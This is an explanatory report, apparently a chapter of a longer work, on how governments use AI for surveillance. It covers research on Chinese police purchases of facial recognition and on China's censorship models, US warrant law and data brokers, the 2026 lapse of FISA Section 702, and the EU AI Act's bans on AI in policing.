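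This evidence supports the claim that design choices *can* enable abuse in a democracy, but it doesn't show that the type of government matters little. The researchers looked only for features that help authoritarian practices. They left features that restrain those practices, such as courts and elections, for later work. They also hand-picked the six systems they studied, so their results can't show how common the problem is. Their table of outcomes suggests that democracy helps, because the two systems that stopped or reportedly stopped were both in countries they class as democracies.

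They gathered most of their material in July and August 2025, before the wave of cancellations. They thought a scattered network like Flock's would be especially hard to dismantle because no single authority is in charge of it. In 2026 that structure helped opponents, who could persuade one council at a time. Midland needed only a vote and 60 days' notice to end its contract. Residents who object to ELITE have no local contract to cancel and must persuade ICE's leadership, a federal court or Congress.

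## China's facial-recognition industry: does AI keep a government in power, and does the government advance AI?

The city council in Midland, Texas, voted to end its contract with Flock. People in China have no comparable way to cancel a police contract, and the ruling Communist Party regards political control as one of its most important goals. Chinese police have also bought a very large amount of facial recognition technology. This makes China a good place to test whether AI helps an authoritarian government stay in power and whether that government's purchases help AI advance. If both are true, each purchase strengthens the government and improves the products it can buy next.

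The main statistical test is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. It found evidence that AI helps keep China's government in power and that the government advances AI. Many economists had expected authoritarian rule and advanced technology to conflict, because people have less reason to build a company that a ruler can seize, and because growth and new technology tend to weaken rulers.

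### What the economists counted

Facial-recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and searches a database for similar lists. In August 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang, a province in north-east China, bought a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. At that size, even very accurate software needs somebody to check its results. If it wrongly matched only one pair of strangers in a million, a search for one face would return about 30 wrong people along with the right one.

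That contract is one of 2,997,105 from 2013 to 2019 in a database kept by China's finance ministry. The economists compared the database with a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software. They found that only 1,095 of these companies had won contracts with police or other security agencies, for a total of 28,023 contracts.

To measure unrest, they used GDELT, a project whose software extracts events from news reports around the world. This gave them 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020, each with a date and a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city). Only about a quarter of the events in an average prefecture were protests. Another 30% were demands, such as for a change of policy, and 45% were threats, such as to start a boycott. The study therefore counts as unrest many things that people said they wanted or might do.

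### Police buy more after unrest

When a prefecture had more unrest in one quarter, its police bought more facial recognition in the next. Roughly 18 more events (one standard deviation) were followed by about 0.7 more contracts (0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest. After the unrest, police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

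Something else could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A fast-growing city, for example, may have more disputes over land and also more money for its police. The economists used the weather to separate these explanations:

1. They collected 18 daily weather measurements, such as rain, thunder and wind, from the station nearest to each prefecture.
2. A statistical procedure called LASSO picked out the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Many of these combined the local weather with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, because weather makes little difference on a day when nobody plans to protest.
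3. They added up the predicted unrest for each quarter and checked whether police bought more AI in the next one.

Weather doesn't depend on how fast a city is growing or how much its police can spend, so if purchases still follow the unrest that weather predicts, the unrest probably caused them. Purchases did follow this unrest, and the effect was 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, larger than in the simple comparison.

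This method works only if weather affects purchases solely through unrest. That would not be true if, for example, a flood destroyed police cameras. But the economists found that weather did not predict purchases when there was no unrest elsewhere, and their result hardly changed when they accounted for local income and government revenue. The study's best-supported claim is that Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest.

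### Does the software reduce unrest?

The economists looked at how strongly prefectures reacted to weather that usually brings unrest. Simply comparing places with a lot of police AI to places with little would be misleading, because police buy the software where they expect trouble, so the software would seem to cause it.

If such weather leads to ten extra events in a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, the results imply that it would lead to about seven or eight in a prefecture with a stock one standard deviation larger. Where police had both more AI and more cameras, the effect of the weather fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, probably because somebody still had to watch the footage, as in London.

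These estimates are imprecise. In the version that accounts for the most other factors, the reduction is 28%, but the usual margin of error runs from about 2% to 54%, so the software may have had almost no effect or may have halved the response to the weather.

The economists also checked whether something other than police AI could explain the lower unrest. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and public banks did not clearly reduce unrest, so better government in places with modern technology is a less likely explanation. Earlier unrest also did not change how the weather affected unrest in a prefecture.

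A year after a Chinese police department bought AI, it hired fewer officers, and more of its recruits went into desk jobs than onto patrol. Rulers then depend on the cooperation of fewer officers who might refuse an order. The government still needs people to check the software's matches, and nothing in the study suggests that Chinese police could do without most of their staff.

### Other explanations for quieter streets

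GDELT can count only events that news organisations report, and the Chinese state controls the country's media. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, from which Beijing can learn what local officials would prefer to hide. Their counts were also close to those from other sources, such as the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia. The results were similar for protests, demands and threats, even though censors presumably care more about some of these than others.

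Random mistakes in the counts would mostly make the effects look smaller than they are. It would be more serious if police who buy facial recognition also get better at keeping witnesses and reporters away. Recorded unrest would then fall in the places with the most AI even if just as many people protested. The economists' checks make this less likely but can't rule it out.

Other kinds of policing are harder to rule out as a cause. The study found that departments that buy facial recognition after a protest also buy cameras and hire analysts, and they may well recruit informants and detain more people too. The economists got nearly the same result after accounting for police hiring. They also checked whether unrest was lower under officials with better chances of promotion, who might try every measure at once, and found no pattern. These tests did not cover informants or detentions. The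 evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that police modernisation centred on facial recognition reduced recorded unrest than for the claim that the software alone did.

The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by the provincial and central governments. In Xinjiang, where China has detained and closely monitored Uyghurs, the provincial government issued almost 40% of the security contracts for AI. The study therefore provides less evidence about the region where surveillance has been harshest.

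Fewer protests also don't mean that people have fewer complaints, since those who are afraid to protest may be as angry as before. Beraja told MIT News, in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, that the technology seems effective in "chilling unrest". But people's silence can even hurt the government. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, points out that a system trained on a frightened population learns from evasive and censored behaviour. If it reacts to weak signals of opposition, it punishes loyal people by mistake, and if it reacts only to strong ones, it misses real opponents.

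Protests after the study period illustrate both the strength and the limits of this kind of control. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, protested against Covid restrictions despite some of the densest camera networks in the world. The New York Times reported that police then used facial recognition and phone data to find participants. Surveillance may have helped the government punish them, and the protests soon stopped, but within weeks the government had also lifted most of the restrictions.

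Beraja and colleagues write that they do not believe China's political stability rests mainly on AI, at least so far. Their results concern the number of local incidents in a quarter, and the party had governed for more than sixty years before facial recognition was widely used.

### Why a police contract can help a company sell to shops

For the second half of the argument, which is about the companies, the economists classified a firm's first government contract as politically motivated if a security agency had signed it after a quarter of above-median unrest. The motive is a guess based on who signed the contract and when. Because a few prefectures account for a large share of the events, a handful of reports may be enough to put a place above the median.

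Chinese companies must register new software with a ministry, so the economists could count each firm's products. A neural network sorted the products by intended customer. For example, "smart city" traffic monitoring was classed as government software, and customer recognition for shops as commercial. The network agreed with human labels about 72% of the time. Firms had about 22 products on average before their first contract. The table shows the number of additional products two years after that contract.

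| Comparison | All software | Government | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| With firms that won no contract | 10.7 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Same, with unrest predicted from weather | 9.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| With firms whose first contract came from a non-security body, such as a school or bank | 9.8 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Same, allowing for the size of the firm and the contract | 4.0 | −0.1 | 2.0 |

The first row shows the main result, an increase of almost 50%. The columns don't add up because some software has no clear customer. Firms that won contracts had not been growing faster beforehand, which suggests the contracts caused the increase.

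The estimates in the last row are much weaker, and none of the three is statistically distinguishable from zero. The economists consider this comparison too strict, because a large contract may be one of the ways police help a company. That objection is fair, and when they used weather to predict unrest, the same comparison gave 4.1 extra products in total and 1.6 commercial ones, both statistically significant. Even so, the benefit specific to working for the police may be less than half the headline figure.

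A contract could also have reduced commercial output, since engineers who work for the police can't work on products for shops at the same time. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) explains that this need not happen, because a company can use the same data or trained algorithm for any number of products. A company that wins a police contract may get access to video from street cameras and to pictures labelled with names. It can use them to train software that follows one face from camera to camera, and a supermarket can use much the same software to follow a shopper from aisle to aisle. Yang told Harvard Magazine, in *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), that companies therefore don't have to choose between government and commercial work.

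To test this explanation, the three economists compared police contracts in prefectures with many cameras per person and in prefectures with few. Both kinds of contract bring a firm money and useful connections, but those in prefectures with more cameras per person should bring more data. Over three years, firms with the data-rich contracts produced about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with the other contracts, a gain of 20%, and 2.9 more products for government, a gain of 52%. The number of cameras is a stand-in for the data a firm received, because nobody outside the firms and the police knows what they shared. Still, the founder of a leading Chinese AI company said in 2019 that the government was the biggest source of data for firms like his.

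As at Meta, data is worth more when more customers can use it. One recording of a Chinese street can help both the police and a chain of shops, and the people in it have not agreed to either use.

### Does repression help innovation, or does spending?

The two studies show that police contracts help the companies that win them, but they are much weaker evidence that authoritarian government is good for technology. Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts signed after unrest with those signed in calmer places. Both kinds raised companies' commercial output, and the contracts signed after unrest raised it at least as much. A company gets money and data whether the police want to catch protesters or car thieves. A democracy that gave its suppliers the same data could presumably get a similar benefit, although privacy law might prevent it from sharing the data.

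The count of products also doesn't measure their quality. The economists describe most of them as small inventions, but the results held for major new versions and for software that recognises faces in video, which is technically harder. Chinese companies also held the top four places in a US government accuracy test that the study cites. So the industry was clearly good at facial recognition, whatever the reason.

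The economists also looked for harm to competitors that had no contracts and found none. If anything, firms based in places with unrest wrote more commercial software. But they studied only facial recognition, so their data would not show whether police demand drew researchers away from medicine or robotics. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) warned in *Data-intensive innovation and the State*, an earlier version of the work on data, that a surveillance state's demand for AI could promote growth and still distort innovation and take resources from other uses.

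Authoritarian rule harms technology companies in other ways. Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, disappeared from public view for months after he criticised financial regulators in October 2020, and the authorities halted a share sale by his company Ant Group that would have been the world's largest. Working for the police can also hurt a company. In 2019 the United States restricted exports of American technology to several of the leading facial-recognition firms, including SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision, because of their part in the repression in Xinjiang. Comparing firms that won contracts with firms that did not leaves out both harms, because it can't measure what the whole industry lost.

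### Who buys the technology abroad

A company that won a politically motivated police contract was 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than one whose first contract came from another public body. This is a large difference because very few firms in the industry export.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, followed the trade itself. They collected 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. Chinese companies made 250 of these sales and American companies 215, so about 85% of the deals had a seller from outside China. The two leading exporters differ more in their customers than in their totals:

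| Average number of deals per buying country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The Chinese pattern is specific to AI, since China sold other advanced technologies about equally to both groups. Chinese foreign aid does not explain the difference. Nor do the bans that IBM, Microsoft and Google placed on some of their own sales, because the pattern was similar before the first ban in 2018. The data come from company announcements and news reports, so they miss secret deals. The results changed little when the economists left out the United States, whose firms might be more embarrassed than Chinese ones to announce a sale to a dictator.

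Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy facial-recognition AI from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the chance of a purchase that year by 7 to 10 percentage points. The economists found no such increase among mature democracies, or in sales from the United States. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, which suggests that these governments were buying whatever might help them keep control.

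It is much less clear that the technology keeps these governments in power. Elections became less free and fair in the countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but this was also true of those that bought more from the United States, though that result is less certain. The economists say that a government's decision to tighten control may explain both the purchases and the decline. Of the 21 undemocratic countries that bought the most during unrest, one became a stable democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least. With so few countries, the gap could be due to chance.

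Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems had no similar decline in their elections. This fits the Peace Research Institute Oslo's view, in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, that the effects of AI depend on a country's existing institutions and the strength of its civil society.

### Language models in censorship and policing

The police contracts in these studies end in 2019 and the unrest data in 2020, before language models were in wide use. The most detailed account of what has changed since then is *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that advises the Australian government. It draws on procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and the researchers' own tests of Chinese models. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian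 governments, paid for the work.

Chinese law requires internet companies to find and remove banned content on their own services. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built AI systems that do this within seconds, and they sell them to smaller companies. Private firms therefore do much of the government's censorship and pay for it as a cost of staying in business. Competition between the sellers makes censorship cheaper and faster. A small company that refused to buy such a system would still have to obey the law, probably by hiring more people.

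The companies still need human reviewers. ASPI looked at more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that software lacks the cultural and political judgement to do the work alone. For example, a new joke about a leader may contain no banned words. Ryan and colleagues expect better models to remove most of this need, which would leave fewer people who can decide to let something through.

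Censorship of AI models starts before the public can use them. Under a 2025 national standard, a developer must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable". It must then check by hand at least 4,000 items from each body of training data, and at least 96% of them must pass. It must also test the finished model with questions from a bank of at least 2,000, covering 31 categories of risk. These rules turn political demands into numerical targets for engineers, and the state doesn't have to read every answer. ASPI's tests, which used 200 images likely to provoke censorship, found that Chinese models restrict their responses to images as well as text.

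Police, courts and prisons are adopting AI too. iFlyTek, a company known for speech recognition, is a major supplier of their language models. Beijing is encouraging courts to use AI to draft paperwork and to recommend verdicts and sentences. Defence lawyers will find these recommendations harder to challenge on appeal than a judge's own reasoning, because nobody can fully explain how the AI reached them.

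Monitoring of minority languages departs from the pattern in facial recognition. The government is developing, and in some cases testing, systems that judge public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated aim of controlling what people communicate in those languages. DeepSeek and most other commercial models are not good enough at these languages, and companies have little reason to improve them because so few customers would pay, so the state funds the work itself. With such a small commercial market, the second half of the "AI-tocracy" cycle, in which police demand also produces goods for everyone else, should be much weaker here.

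Fergus Ryan, who co-wrote the ASPI study, told CIVICUS in *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) that the propaganda aims to change what people take to be real, not only to delete facts. ASPI's tests show what the models refuse or distort, but they did not measure what Chinese users believe afterwards. The experiments on political advertising in the United States are a reason not to assume a large effect.

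ASPI's documents are good evidence of what agencies want and have bought, but a purchase order doesn't show how often a system is right or whether officers use it. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of *AI-tocracy*, although its data are public, or a similar study of language models. Such a study might compare places that began monitoring a minority language at different times, but it would need reliable reports of dissent from Tibet and Xinjiang, where independent journalists can rarely work.

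## Legal limits in the United States and Europe, and what they leave open

American and European police need an outsider's permission, usually a judge's, for many kinds of surveillance, while Chinese police mostly approve their own. But lawmakers and courts made most of the American and European rules for particular methods, such as searching a house or tapping a telephone, and an agency can often get the same information in a way the rules don't cover.

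### When American police need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches". Police generally need a warrant from a judge to search for evidence of a crime. To get one, they must describe what they want to search and show probable cause, meaning good reason to believe they will find evidence. They don't need a warrant if what they do doesn't count as a search. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has mostly decided what counts as a search by asking whether the police intruded on something people reasonably expect to keep private.

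In the 1970s the US Supreme Court held that people can't expect privacy in records they give to a business, such as cheques they pass to a bank or numbers they dial through a phone company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. A mobile phone sends records of its location to businesses all day, so under the doctrine its owner's movements could have been left unprotected.

The Court refused to go that far in Carpenter v. United States (2018). Police investigating robberies had ordered a phone company, without a warrant, to hand over seven days of a suspect's location records. The Court ruled that this was a search because such records reveal visits to doctors, private homes and political offices, exist for everyone who carries a phone, and let police trace past movements. It also reasoned that the suspect had not really chosen to share them, since people can hardly manage without a phone.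 The ruling covered seven or more days of records and left open whether police could obtain fewer without a warrant.

The Supreme Court answered that question in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, police got a warrant ordering Google to list the phones within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Google supplied data on 19 phones without naming their owners. Police narrowed these to nine and then to three, one of which belonged to Okello Chatrie. The Court ruled six to three that obtaining even two hours of location data is a search. It said that police could otherwise check who had attended events such as protest marches and political rallies.

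The Court left a lower court to decide whether this warrant, which covered everyone nearby and named no suspect, was valid. Google has since moved location histories onto users' phones and says it can no longer answer such requests. Police who want a list of phones at a crime scene now have more reason to go to a data broker, where no judge is involved.

### Why agencies say they can buy the same records

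Brokers' data, which Webloc uses, can show much of what Google's records showed. *Laundering Data* (Rahbar, 2022) explains that agencies think they can buy it without a warrant because the Fourth Amendment does not regulate purchases on the open market, so the government can claim the same right to buy as any company. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the US military, does not read Carpenter as requiring a warrant to buy commercially available data for intelligence, according to a statement quoted in *End-Running Warrants*. Most government lawyers who have considered such purchases agree, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law.

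Ordinary legislation doesn't close the gap. A 1986 law stops phone and internet companies from volunteering customers' records to the government, but a broker can buy data from an app and sell it to the FBI. Critics call this the data-broker loophole. Wyden (2026) said in *FISA*, a speech to the Senate, that FBI director Kash Patel had confirmed in early 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' location data.

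Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, compares agencies' purchases of location data to police paying a landlord $100 for a spare key because they have no warrant to search the tenant's home (Resch, in *Surveillance for Sale*). The comparison is imperfect because brokers also sell location data to other businesses, while landlords don't sell keys to the public. But the agencies' argument that anyone can buy the data is also imperfect, since few ordinary buyers could get a tool like Webloc, which searches the movements of millions of phones.

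Chatrie also weakens the claim that people gave up their privacy by agreeing to an app's terms. The Court said that someone who uses ordinary phone features isn't sharing their data in the normal sense of the word. But police had demanded the records in that case, and the Court hasn't yet decided whether buying them makes a difference. A case on that question may take years to reach the Court, because defendants rarely learn that police used bought data.

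### Two bills that would require a warrant

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop government agencies from buying location data, the contents of messages and other sensitive records that they would need a court order to demand. The House of Representatives passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

The Government Surveillance Reform Act goes further. Its sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lofgren's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), lists these changes among others:

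- Federal agencies would need a warrant to buy Americans' data from brokers.
- Federal police would need one to obtain Americans' location, web browsing, search and chatbot records, and data from their cars.
- Agencies would need one to read Americans' messages collected under Section 702, except in emergencies.

The second change would protect both what Americans tell ChatGPT or Meta AI and what brokers sell about them. Police would lose some leads, since bought data is most useful when they have no suspect yet and little evidence to show a judge. Montana accepted that loss for its own police in 2025, when it became the first state to restrict such purchases, but a state law can't limit what ICE or the FBI buys.

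### How Section 702 reaches Americans' messages

Section 702 is the part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from US providers without individual warrants. It works in five steps:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, reviews the rules and can approve collection for up to a year.
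2. Agencies choose targets, who must be foreigners believed to be abroad. They had an estimated 349,823 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). No judge approves each one.
3. The government orders American phone, email and internet companies to hand over the targets' communications.
4. If an American has written to a target, the exchange goes into the database too.
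5. The FBI and other agencies can search the database for a particular American's name, email address or phone number.

Most of the political dispute is about the fifth step. The FBI does not need a warrant for these searches, although it would need one to take the same messages from the American's own email account. CSIS's *Section 702*, a Washington think tank's defence of the law, argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds. It compares the searches to FBI agents looking at a suspect's tax return, which the government already has. The surveillance court has accepted this view four times.

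Other courts have been less sure. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York held that a search for an American's messages is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. Locke Step recounts in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that a judge in Brooklyn later found that the FBI had violated a US resident's rights by searching without a warrant, but still let prosecutors use the evidence. The tax comparison also leaves out how the government got the data. Unlike taxpayers, who know they are sending a return to the state, Americans who write to a friend abroad don't know that their friend is a target.

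The FBI has a poor record with these searches. In a 2022 opinion, the surveillance court counted more than 278,000 improper ones, including searches for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Congress tightened the rules in 2024, and the official *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) shows that searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. The number then rose by about a third, to 7,413, in 2025. Wyden says that "sensitive" searches, which can target elected officials, journalists or leaders of political organisations, more than tripled that year, and that the FBI has refused to explain why.

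### How the law lapsed while the surveillance continued

On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved another year of collection but objected to how agencies searched the data. Its opinion is still secret. According to press reports summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, analysts could filter a set of messages down to those of one American, and did so without the approval, written justification and records that the law has required since 2024. The court considered this a search for that person and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The Justice Department reportedly appealed. The administration missed a 13 September legal deadline to publish the opinion or a summary.

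Eight days after the ruling, the official fact sheet reported that 98.9% of the FBI's reviewed searches for Americans followed the rules. That figure could be accurate without reflecting the problem the court found, because reviewers don't check searches that the system hasn't logged as searches. The filters also make the count of 7,413 searches less reliable. Goitein (2026), who directs the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant rule, told Congress that the true number may be much higher. The gap may have narrowed since then, because uses of an FBI filter now count as separate searches, according to a report by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, cited in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026).

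Section 702 was due to expire in April, but Congress extended it for short periods, most recently to 12 June. In late April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew it until 2029, with criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules but no warrant requirement. In a 47 to 52 vote on 5 June, the Senate refused to take up that bill (Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*).

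President Trump had meanwhile chosen Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte was a housing regulator known for using his position to attack people Trump saw as enemies. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reported that Democrats who normally support the law said they would not renew it while Pulte was Trump's choice. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218, and the law lapsed the next day.

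The surveillance continued after the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders issued under the law remain valid until they expire, so the March approval allows collection until 17 March 2027. Companies must still comply or risk fines of $250,000 a day. Pulte's successor, Jay Clayton, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected.

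After March, agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target whose messages they wanted from American companies, and would have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. They could hardly prepare 350,000 such applications, so most of the collection would presumably end or move to other methods. In June, two Republican committee chairmen had already urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

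In the autumn, supporters tried to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Democrats had just won both chambers and would take control in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, favours renewal and warned that the new Congress would pass "a very different 702" (Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Twenty-seven campaign groups objected that members who wanted a warrant rule could show it only by voting against the whole defence bill. Trump complicated the plan by demanding that his elections bill pass with the renewal.

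The attempt had not succeeded by 3 December. Senate majority leader John Thune said that day that negotiations were continuing and that the text of a combined spending and defence bill might appear over the weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). In late October, neither chamber's version of the defence bill had contained Section 702.

### Security, abuse and AI searches

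The agencies' best evidence for the programme is how much they use it. According to the oversight board's staff, almost two-thirds of the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, contained information from Section 702 in 2025. Officials also put its contribution to the FBI's technical reporting at 95% on cyber threats and 53% on China. Even Wyden, the law's leading critic in the Senate, calls it "undeniably a useful tool".

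Those percentages measure the whole programme, which consists mostly of spying on foreigners, something few critics want to end. A warrant rule would affect only the searches for Americans. The board's staff learned of several threats to people and infrastructure that agencies had stopped with the help of such searches. These cases are a better argument against a warrant rule, since waiting for a judge could delay agents in an emergency. However, the reform bill has an emergency exception, and the public can't check whether the FBI could have met the probable cause standard in those cases. The staff also worry that the 2024 rules have made some agents reluctant to run proper searches.

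House Intelligence Committee Democrats point to more than 50 reforms that Congress made to FISA in 2024, but the same law widened the range of companies that must assist with the surveillance. Goitein calls the new range "dizzying". The Justice Department told the oversight board that it applies the change only to services that an earlier court ruling had unexpectedly excluded.

Critics also fear what AI could do with the data. In his April speech, Wyden quoted a warning from the head of an AI company then in dispute with the Pentagon that AI can assemble scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Wyden had asked several leading AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyse Americans' data from bulk surveillance, and none denied that they could.

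The search rules may not cover analysis by a language model. They apply when someone uses a term, such as a name, to retrieve messages. If a model instead read everything in the database and listed the Americans who discussed a protest, nobody would have typed in a name, so it is unclear whether this would count as a search for each of them. The court's objection to the filters suggests that judges might decide it does, but the court's reasoning is secret. Cost would not be an obstacle, because if each of the 350,000 targets exchanged 50 short messages a day, the cheapest OpenAI model in the earlier calculation could read them all for about $44 a day. Since agencies already hold the messages, limits on searching them are the main protection Americans have left.

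### What the EU AI Act bans

US law mainly restricts how the government gets information. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also restricts what police may do with information they already have. Its bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and four of them matter most for policing:

- **Live facial recognition.** Police may not use AI to identify people from their faces or other physical features in public places as events happen, apart from the exceptions below.
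- **Crime prediction.** Nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits.
- **Face databases.** Nobody may build a facial recognition database by copying pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.
- **Sensitive categories.** Nobody may use AI to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, with an exception for sorting lawfully acquired data.

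Police can use live facial recognition for three purposes: to search for missing people and particular victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to try to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack; and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A national law must allow the practice, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start before applying for approval, but they must apply within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

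The word "solely" narrows the ban on crime prediction. Police can still use software to help a person assess a suspect if the assessment is based on facts linked to a crime. They can generally also predict which streets will have burglaries. The ban wouldn't apply to a tool like Palantir's ELITE, because it estimates where someone lives and doesn't predict crimes.

The Act also treats facial recognition on recorded footage more leniently than live use, although the result for someone in the crowd can be the same. Police may search recordings if there is a link to a crime, the threat of one or a missing person. They normally need permission within 48 hours when they look for a known suspect, but not when they first try to identify one. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to postpone the obligations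 for such high-risk systems to December 2027. They kept the policing bans and agreed to add a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

Hungary showed why the difference between live and recorded footage matters. In March 2025 its parliament made it easier to ban LGBT events such as Budapest Pride, and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended a banned event. Tens of thousands of people still marched that June. Attending a banned event was a minor offence with a fine of up to about €500, so none of the exceptions that allow live facial recognition could apply. Police could still photograph the crowd and search for the faces later, unless courts considered the delay so short that the search counted as live.

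The largest gap in the Act is national security. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if the user is a private contractor. If police use the same system for ordinary crime, the rules apply. Governments wanted this exclusion because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. The exclusion exempts the organisations with the most secret surveillance systems from the bans.

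### What Privacy International found in Britain

Britain has left the EU, so the AI Act doesn't bind its police or intelligence agencies. In November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study of how the intelligence agencies use AI and which rules they must follow. The group concludes that the agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data. It thinks the software can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and pick out intelligence targets. It compares the possible change in surveillance with the spread of the unencrypted internet in the 1990s.

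The researchers relied on indirect evidence: leaked documents, vague requests to suppliers and public statements, such as a 2024 article in which the heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, wrote about using AI to find important information in large amounts of data. Funding is easier to confirm. In 2025 the British government gave its National Security Strategic Investment Fund another £330 million over four years for technologies with both civilian and security uses, which may include AI. None of this shows how often agencies use AI to study British citizens, or what happens to those people afterwards.

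Privacy International finds that Britain regulates AI little and often exempts its intelligence agencies from the rules it does make. Its conclusion that the agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences" is too sweeping if it includes the collection of data, because under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 a minister and an independent judicial commissioner must both approve warrants to intercept messages. But this check applies mainly to getting and keeping data. Once an agency lawfully holds a large set of records, it can use a new model to learn far more from them than anyone expected when the commissioner gave approval. A separate part of British data protection law covers the agencies, and a minister can certify that national security requires an exemption from much of it.

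### Tracking people who attended a protest

Suppose 10,000 people march through a city to oppose deportations, and a few of them break windows. The authorities want to know who came. The table shows what a federal agency could do in the United States and what the police could do in an EU country.

| Method | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Demand phone locations from a company | Needs a warrant; unclear whether one can cover a whole crowd | Needs approval from a court or independent body, and a serious crime or threat |
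| Buy phone locations from a broker | Open: no federal law requires a warrant | Not covered by the AI Act; data protection law requires a legal basis |
| Recognise faces live | Open under federal law; some cities ban it | Forbidden for identifying people who merely attend; possible with approval in the three exceptions |
| Recognise faces in recordings | Open under federal law; some cities ban it | Must be strictly necessary under data protection law; AI Act limits postponed to December 2027 |
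| Search a marcher's messages to a foreign target | Needs the FBI's own approval but no judge | Depends on national law |
| Predict who will commit a crime | Open under federal law | Forbidden if based solely on a profile |

In the United States, a nurse who marched peacefully has a strong constitutional claim if an agency orders her phone company to disclose her location, even for a two-hour period, but a much weaker one if the agency buys the same information and uses it to trace her phone to her home. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents use their right to protest, but it makes an exception for authorised law enforcement. An agency investigating windows broken during the march would probably rely on that exception to keep a record of the nurse's attendance, even though she broke nothing.

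If she had written to a Section 702 target abroad, the FBI could also search for her name. FBI rules forbid searching for her only because she protested. But an FBI supervisor or lawyer decides whether the reason for a search is good enough, and a judge sees the case only later, if at all. Congress wrote this approval rule into law in 2024, after the searches for people arrested in the George Floyd protests, so those searches don't show how well the rule works.

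In an EU country, police could not use live facial recognition to identify a woman in a crowd merely because she was there. They might get approval to look for a suspected terrorist in the same crowd, and the software would then scan her face too. They could also search recordings for people who broke windows there. If she were standing next to one of them, police might identify her as a possible witness or, by mistake, as a suspect.

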